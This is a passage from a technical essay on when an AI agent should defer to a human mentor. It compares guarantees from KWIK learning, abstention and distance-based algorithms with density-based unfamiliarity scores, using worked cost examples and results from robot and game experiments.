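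Plaut's agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, lists a 2026 successor by Liaw and Plaut that gives guarantees for learning without a mentor. Plaut treats learning without a mentor as a separate problem, for situations where nobody is available to answer and the agent has to be cautious by itself.

### Asking when the remaining hypotheses disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) takes an older approach. It defines a learner that must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know", in which case it observes the answer. A single inaccurate answer fails the whole run, and the chance of failure must stay below a set level. The number of "I don't know" replies must also have a limit. This approach needs neither distances nor probabilities over world-models.

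If there are finitely many hypotheses and no noise, a simple rule is enough. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If they all give the same answer for a new input, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and discards the hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with H hypotheses says it at most H − 1 times.

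Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar with an instigator, who starts a fight whenever present, and a peacemaker, who prevents it. The learner has to predict whether a given group of patrons will fight. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times, although there are 1,024 possible groups. Suppose Ann and Bob come in alone and fight. One of them must be the instigator, and the peacemaker must be one of the other eight, which leaves 16 pairs. The learner can now predict that Carl and Dee alone will not fight, even though it has no observations of either of them.

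As in the Bayesian theorems, the truth has to be among the hypotheses. An ensemble is a poor substitute for the full set of hypotheses, since its networks can all make the same error. The guarantee also requires more data when there is noise. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 0.05, with at most a 1 percent chance of failure, the learner in the paper needs about 1,060 tosses.

Even without noise, a learner that refuses to guess can have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when certain features, out of n, are all present. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas one that must never be wrong can need a number of "I don't know" replies that grows as 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with on the order of a million "I don't know" replies.

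Recent work allows a few mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) uses a model in which most inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert others, and the learner can't tell which are which. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on ordinary inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can limit its mistakes to the order of d · log T, where d is the VC dimension, while abstaining on at most two ordinary inputs on average. So knowing where ordinary inputs lie provably helps, at least if the learner also has the right class of hypotheses. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) covers the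 harder case where the labels may not fit any hypothesis in the class.

In the basic version of these models, the learner sees the true label after every input. In a variant, it sees the label only if it did not abstain. An agent with a mentor is in the opposite position to the learner in the variant, since it learns the right action only when it abstains and asks.

### Four demands on the signal

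The theorems use very different signals, but they suggest four requirements for an agent that defers to a mentor. The next section checks a density score against them.

1. When the signal permits the agent to act, the action must cost little more than the mentor's would.
2. The signal must permit more actions as the mentor provides more answers.
3. The signal must depend on the action that the agent proposes.
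4. All this must hold on the inputs that the agent's own choices bring about.

The theorems differ most in how much harm they allow an error to do. A learner that knows what it knows must make no significant errors, so its theorem needs no link between distance and harm. The distance algorithm allows errors but limits the harm from each one. The Bayesian agents are unlikely to be the first to cause a given event, but they may repeat harm that has happened before. A low error rate is not enough in any of these cases. In the example with 10,000 sections, each wrong action was almost harmless, but together they were almost certainly fatal. If an agent will make 100 mistakes and its designer accepts a total added risk of 1 percent, each mistake can add only 0.01 percentage points on average.

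The distance algorithm's guarantee also depends on storing only inputs that the mentor has labelled, so that no other data lower the signal. If the agent also stored its own actions as if the mentor had approved them, it could act at a distance r from the last approved case, treat that as a precedent, and move another r. After 100 such steps it could be 100r from anything the mentor had seen, and the limit on the loss from an error would be 100 times higher. The Bayesian agents can safely learn from what happens when they act alone, but only because the true environment is among their world-models.

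The Bayesian agents meet the third demand by evaluating plans, so one action can be safe in a situation where another is not. The framework of Li, Littman and Walsh can meet it if each input describes an action as well as a situation. In one of their examples, the learner predicts the cost of each road on a map, and can know the cost of one road out of a junction but not another.

The fourth demand rules out the common assumption that inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) makes this assumption about the questions users send to an agent, which answers them or passes them to an expert. The assumption may be reasonable for a help desk, where one answer has little effect on the next question, but it fails for a car, because a small steering error takes the car towards the edge of the road, where a good driver's examples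 are scarce. The other theorems allow inputs to depend on what the agent did before, but the version of the distance theorem that relies on VC dimension still needs them to be spread out. Its bound on regret grows with 1/σ, which is about a million if a robot can place its arm anywhere in a unit square to within a thousandth of the square's width.

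## Whether a density score can decide when to ask for help

Suppose an agent acts alone when the feature density of its input is high and asks its mentor when the density is low. For this to be safe, the agent's action must be little worse than the mentor's whenever the density is high. Under feature collapse, an unfamiliar input can have the same features as a familiar one, so its density can be high however bad the agent's action would be.

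### Why collapse breaks local generalization

The distance algorithm limits the harm from a wrong action by assuming local generalization. If the agent measures distances between features, the assumption has to hold in feature space. There must be a finite L such that, for any inputs x and x′,

| s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

As before, m(x) is the mentor's action at x, and s(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe.

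Suppose the agent filling a 15 mg prescription has a network that gives a 1.5 mg label (x) and a 15 mg label (x′) the same features. The mentor would give ten tablets for x and one for x′. If giving one tablet at x has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the left side is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The right side is L · 0 = 0 for any finite L, so local generalization fails. Requiring local generalization only at very short distances doesn't help, because the distance here is already zero.

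Near-collapse is almost as bad as full collapse. If the features of the two labels are 0.001 apart, L must be at least 0.2/0.001 = 200. If an agent acts whenever an approved case lies within 0.05, the limit on the added risk of an action is then at least 200 × 0.05 = 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A bi-Lipschitz feature map would preserve local generalization at a price. If the assumption holds for the raw inputs with constant L, and the features keep at least a fraction a of every distance, then

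| s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ (L/a) · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

For the stack of ten residual blocks described earlier, a is about 0.001, so the guaranteed constant is about a thousand times larger. A network that reduces the number of dimensions has no positive a.

The harmless kind of collapse described earlier doesn't break the assumption, because when the same action is equally safe for both inputs, the left side is also zero.

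### Density compared with the nearest approved case

The distance algorithm lets the agent act if the mentor chose the same action at one nearby input. A density score instead counts all the training inputs, including those on which no mentor acted. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, for example, trained its anomaly detector on observations from the agent's own runs through the training levels. A low anomaly score therefore meant only that the agent had been somewhere similar, whether or not anyone had approved what it did there.

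An agent that relies on density also needs many examples of a situation before it can stop asking for help, while the distance check needs only one. Suppose a driving agent has 100,000 stored scenes, and a mentor shows it how to get past a fallen tree. Under the distance check, the agent can use that answer the next time it meets a nearly identical scene. The fitted density hardly changes, because the new scene is only one in 100,001. If fallen trees continue to make up one scene in 100,000, their density stays low however many answers the mentor gives, and the agent never stops asking about them. Resetting the threshold to flag the lowest 1 percent of scenes also keeps the agent asking, at a rate of roughly 10,000 questions per million steps, whereas the theorems require the rate to fall towards zero.

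The proposed action doesn't affect the score either. Suppose the cat and dog classes from the earlier example are two actions. DDU's density reaches its maximum of 0.04 at the centre of the dog examples, so the agent is allowed to act there, even if it is about to take the "cat" action. But that density is not evidence for the "cat" action. The density of the cat examples alone is about 10⁻⁹ at that point, so a score that used only the examples for the proposed action would raise an alarm.

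*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that the distance check "could be modeled as an out-of-distribution detector score". The proof requires that the harm from a wrong action be limited when the check passes, and that the check not fail too often. Any score with both properties could replace the distance.

A density can provide such a score. For each action, the score is a sum of bumps of radius r, one centered on each input at which the mentor chose that action. The sum is above zero exactly when at least one of those inputs lies within r of the new input, so a threshold of zero reproduces the distance check. This still requires a representation in which local generalization holds.

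The usual detectors are not built this way. For instance, the single Gaussian fitted earlier to inputs at 10 and −10 has its highest density at 0, where there are no examples. So I think the suggestion holds for a detector designed for the purpose, but not for DDU or similar detectors.

The theorems also require the signal to work on inputs that the agent's own choices lead to. Density does better on this requirement. When small errors carry a car towards the edge of the road, the scenes become unlike those in the training data, so the density should fall. As with the distance check, though, the engineer must exclude the agent's own unapproved steps from the estimate, and the alarm may come only after the mistake that led to the unfamiliar scenes.

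### When a question is worth its cost

Proofs are about worst cases, and a score that fails to satisfy them might still be useful on average. Let ℓ(a, x) be the loss from action a at input x, including any later harm, and let c be the cost of a question. If a is the agent's proposed action, it should ask when

E[ ℓ(a, x) ] − E[ ℓ(m(x), x) ] > c

The left side is the loss the agent can expect to avoid by asking. It is small if the agent is probably right or if the mentor would probably make the same mistake. Suppose an error incurs a loss of 100 and a question incurs a loss of 1. An agent with a 30 percent chance of error should ask a mentor with a 5 percent chance, because it avoids an expected loss of 25, but it should not ask a mentor who also has a 30 percent chance. Density doesn't measure the mentor's accuracy, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

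The rule is based only on the present input. If the agent can reuse the answer later, a question may be worth asking even when its burden outweighs its immediate benefit. The burden of each question can also grow with the number of questions, since people who receive too many alerts start to ignore them.

In an example with 10,000 cases, the same costs and a mentor who is always right, a density score flags 100 cases from a rare group that the agent handles well. It misses 20 cases of a new kind whose features look familiar.

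| Cases | Number | Agent's error rate | Flagged? | Expected loss if the agent acts | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,880 | 0.01% | No | 99 | 9,880 |
| Rare group | 100 | 0.5% | Yes | 50 | 100 |
| New but familiar-looking | 20 | 50% | No | 1,000 | 20 |

Asking about the rare group costs 100 and saves at most 50. Missing the new cases costs 1,000, when questions about all of them would have cost 20. The totals for different policies are:

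| Policy | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 1,149 |
| Ask when density is low | 1,199 |
| Ask about 100 cases at random | 1,237 |
| Ask only about the 20 new cases | 169 |
| Always ask | 10,000 |

In this example, the density score is better than asking at random but worse than never asking. I chose the numbers to show both kinds of error, and small changes to them would reverse the result. If the error rate in the rare group were 5 percent, the same 100 questions would save 500. If the score also caught just two of the 20 new cases, the savings would offset all its false alarms, because each catch saves an expected 50 and each question loses only 1.

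An engineer can't tell from a benchmark AUROC which situation they are in, because that depends on the agent's error rates on flagged and unflagged cases.

Ebtekar and Cohen mention learning to defer, in which the system compares learned success rates for the agent and the expert. This estimates the left side of the rule directly, but it needs past cases similar to the present one. They point out that their own novelty signal is meant for situations where the agent has no learned model. The best argument for some measure of unfamiliarity is that nobody can estimate the success rates in a situation unlike any with known outcomes.

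### Experiments with agents that ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* compares several signals for deciding when an agent should ask for help. The agent played the video game in which the coin had always been at the right-hand wall during training. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin elsewhere, served as the mentor. The researchers ran the first agent on 1,000 such levels and compared how often it reached the coin with each signal when it asked for help equally often.

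Five of the signals measured uncertainty in the agent's action probabilities, and there was no significant difference between them. The others came from Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere, then scores a new input by its distance from the centre. Deep SVDD assumes, as density scores do, that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the training data, although it doesn't estimate a density. The researchers applied it to the raw images and, separately, to the agent's own features.

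Deep SVDD was better than action probabilities at deciding when to ask for help, and it did better with the agent's features than with raw images. But an agent that asked at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the agents that used action probabilities. The researchers suspect that random requests helped because they came throughout the level, so some came before the agent had passed the coin. Deep SVDD with the agent's features also asked throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

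To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two policies for asking on the new levels themselves, which a designer usually couldn't do in advance. One received the raw image and the other the agent's features:

| Input to the policy | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the image had learned to ask about the coin. The policy that saw only the features asked near ledges, where the coin often was and where the agent needed to judge a jump. The researchers conclude that the features do not represent the coin at all. That goes a little too far, because the policy might have failed to use information that was there. Training a classifier to find the coin from the features would be a more direct test. Still, the result is consistent with the argument in the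 section on familiar-looking inputs, because during training the agent could succeed by running right without looking for the coin.

Both policies did far better than every other method, including the mentor playing alone. So the features did contain information about when help was worthwhile, but that information was about ledges, which were familiar. A policy could learn this from the results of asking, which a density score does not use.

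In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They evaluated more than 2,600 policies. In each environment, the agent had mastered one set of tasks and then faced a different set, during which it could hand control to a simulated expert. Each step under the expert's control reduced the total reward by α times the average reward per step. With α = 1, an agent that always handed over control would receive about zero total reward. The researchers combined results for several values of α into one score.

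No method was the best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's action probabilities, or on the numbers used to compute them, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten. This is less favourable to anomaly detection than the coin game result, which suggests that the ranking depends on the environment. The comparison also included versions of Deep SVDD that used raw observations instead of features, so it tests unfamiliarity scores in general more than feature density.

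Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause of the weak results. The agent had no access to the expert or the new tasks before the test, so they chose thresholds by simulation, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the agent and the real agent as the expert. Choosing thresholds from the true test results instead made little difference in most environments. But replacing the simple threshold rules with policies trained on the test tasks gave large improvements in ten of the 19 environments. Trained policies that received the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. The main problem was therefore that one number contained too little information about when to ask, and a better threshold would not have solved it.

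### Detecting robot failures from features

Feature scores do better at predicting when a robot is about to fail. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) fits scores to successful runs only, then raises an alarm when a new run differs too much from them. A flow-based density estimator was particularly effective among the signals it compares, and the method detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors. It also has the advantage of needing no examples of failure, which can be dangerous and expensive to collect.

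Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, tested a score very similar to DDU's. They studied robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements. For each movement, they compute the Mahalanobis distance of the last-layer features from those of the training data, then use the largest distance as the score. A learned flow-based estimator on the same features did no better on average.

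The detector combines the density score with a check on the robot's plans. The robot carries out the first part of each planned sequence and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably in trouble. The detector raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold.

The experiments used two controllers, π₀.₅ and X-VLA, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if most alarms correspond to real failures and most failures raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. I computed the averages in the bottom row from the reported results.

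| Task and controller | Feature distance | Plan consistency | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π₀.₅ | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, π₀.₅ | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Cups, π₀.₅ | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 12 combinations | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Seligmann and colleagues emphasize that combining the two signals is reliable across tasks, and the combination usually came close to the better of the two. But plan consistency alone was slightly more accurate on average, because adding a weaker signal also adds its false alarms. Feature distance did tend to give earlier warnings. It also worked better than plan consistency when the robot repeated the same failed movement in a loop or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene, since consecutive plans can agree perfectly in those cases.

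Both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, since neither its features nor its plans need look unusual.

*SAFE* (2025) uses failed runs as well as successful ones. It reports that when one such controller fails, its features fall in the same region, a "failure zone", even for different tasks. If an engineer fitted a density estimate to all of a robot's past runs, and failures were common, the failure zone would be dense and failing states would score as familiar.

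The decision to ask for help also depends on whether the mentor can prevent the predicted failure. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on logs of simulated robots exploring tunnels with occasional human guidance. The network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much would result from human help, and it learned from rewards when to send an alert.

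Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, the robot sent an alert if it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In the third, it used the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
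| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by useful help | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The teams explored more with fewer interruptions. Most alerts came when the network predicted little progress without help, and among those cases, alerts were more common when it predicted that help would be useful. This is close to the decision rule above. The study did not include a density score, so it doesn't show that density would have done worse. Outcomes are also easy to collect for stuck robots, because getting stuck is common and usually harmless, but this way of learning isn't possible for a failure that must never happen even once.

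### Adding ensemble disagreement

The obvious fix is to add a second signal that misses different inputs. An agent could ask for help when density is low or when several networks disagree about what to do. If each signal missed 60 percent of dangerous inputs independently, the agent would fail to ask on only 36 percent of them, but it would still fail on 60 percent if both signals missed the same inputs.

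Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how the engineer builds the ensemble. Several final layers that share one feature map can't separate inputs that the map has merged. Li and colleagues note the same limit for methods that combine a feature score with class scores. Networks with separate feature maps can separate some of those inputs, but they might all ignore a decimal point if no training label depended on one.

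In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose disagreement catches 10 of the 20 new cases and adds 100 false alarms among the ordinary ones. Asking the resulting 110 questions avoids an expected loss of 500, for a net gain of about 390. So even a mediocre second signal can be worth having if it catches cases that the density score misses.

An engineer who is short of mentor time might instead have the agent ask for help only when both signals fire. This would remove many of the flags on the rare group, where the networks mostly agree. It would also miss every dangerous input that either signal misses, so it is a poor choice if mistakes are irreversible.

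### Calibrating the threshold on the mentor's answers

A threshold set at a percentile of the training densities does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. To take that harm into account, the engineer can ask the mentor about a sample of inputs at different densities and record how much worse the agent's own action would have been than the mentor's. The engineer can then set the threshold at the density where the average difference equals the burden of asking a question.

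In the example, calibration would show that the flagged cases have an error rate of 0.5 percent, below the 1 percent at which asking becomes worthwhile. The agent would stop asking about them, which would lower the total cost by 50. But calibration would not reveal the 20 new cases. They have the same density as 9,880 ordinary ones, and the average error rate at that density is only 0.11 percent, so the agent would act on all of them without asking. Even the best possible threshold leaves a total cost of 1,149, almost all of it from the new cases, because calibration can only make the best use of the information already in the score. This agrees with Danesh and colleagues' finding that better thresholds made little difference.

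Calibration also requires about 300 answers without a single error for the engineer to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, a sample of that size contains no errors only 22 percent of the time. Even when calibration succeeds, it uses 300 answers and saves 50 per 10,000 cases, so it takes 60,000 cases to save as many answers as it used.

Calibrating on successful runs alone is easier, but it controls only false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that guaranteeing that failures are detected would also require data from unsuccessful runs. Even that data would not include new kinds of failure.

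### Random audits

Because dangerous cases can look familiar, the agent should sometimes ask for help at random, even when the density score doesn't flag a case. Random questions don't depend on the score, so they can reveal errors it misses, and they give an unbiased estimate of the error rate among unflagged cases. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* already includes them.

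Audits are slow to find rare problems. If the agent in the example asks for help with 1 percent of its 9,900 unflagged cases, it has an 18 percent chance of catching at least one of the 20 new ones. Over 15 such batches the chance rises to 95 percent, but by then the agent will have made about 150 errors on the new kind of case. Audits can therefore reveal a recurring problem but can't prevent the first irreversible mistake.

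Theoretical guarantees can require far more auditing than this. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, the agent starts a random stretch under a mentor with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and the stretches slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, that probability is 1 percent at step one million and a stretch lasts about 230 steps, so the agent would spend about 70 percent of its time following a mentor. At step one trillion, it would spend about 4 percent of its time doing so.

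If the 1.5 mg and 15 mg labels have the same features, the agent can't tell them apart even after the mentor points out the mistake. The engineer would have to retrain the feature map with training targets that depend on the decimal point, or add a separate check that reads the dose from the original image.

### One cheap alarm among several

The case for density is stronger if low density can prompt the agent to ask for help but high density doesn't count as permission to act. Asking when density is low can miss some errors and still be worthwhile, as long as it prevents more loss than the questions cause. If an error is a loss of 100 and a question is a loss of 1, the mentor needs to prevent an error in more than one flagged case in 100. Treating high density as permission to act would require it to rule out serious errors wherever it occurs, and neither the theory nor the experiments support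 that.

A density score also takes little computation. The combined detector of Seligmann and colleagues increased the time per decision from 136 to 139 milliseconds for one controller and from 77 to 78 for the other. Preparation took about an hour for one of their tasks. An ensemble of five networks would multiply the computation by about five. A density score also needs no record of past questions, unlike a learned predictor of the mentor's usefulness, so it can work from the first day, before there are enough answers to train anything better.

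When the engineer has answers from the mentor, the nearest approved case is a better guide than the density score to when the agent may act. The density score can still detect faults that nobody thought to record, such as a broken camera or a scan of the wrong organ.

Higher stakes make the alarm more useful, but they also make it riskier to rely on the alarm alone. If an error cost 10,000 instead of 100, the flags on the rare group would save 5,000 at a cost of 100, so questions that had seemed wasteful would be worth asking. But the 20 new cases that weren't flagged would cost 100,000. With stakes this high, an agent should act alone only when it has a positive reason to, such as a similar case in which the mentor approved the same action. Otherwise it should ask, even if the input looks familiar.
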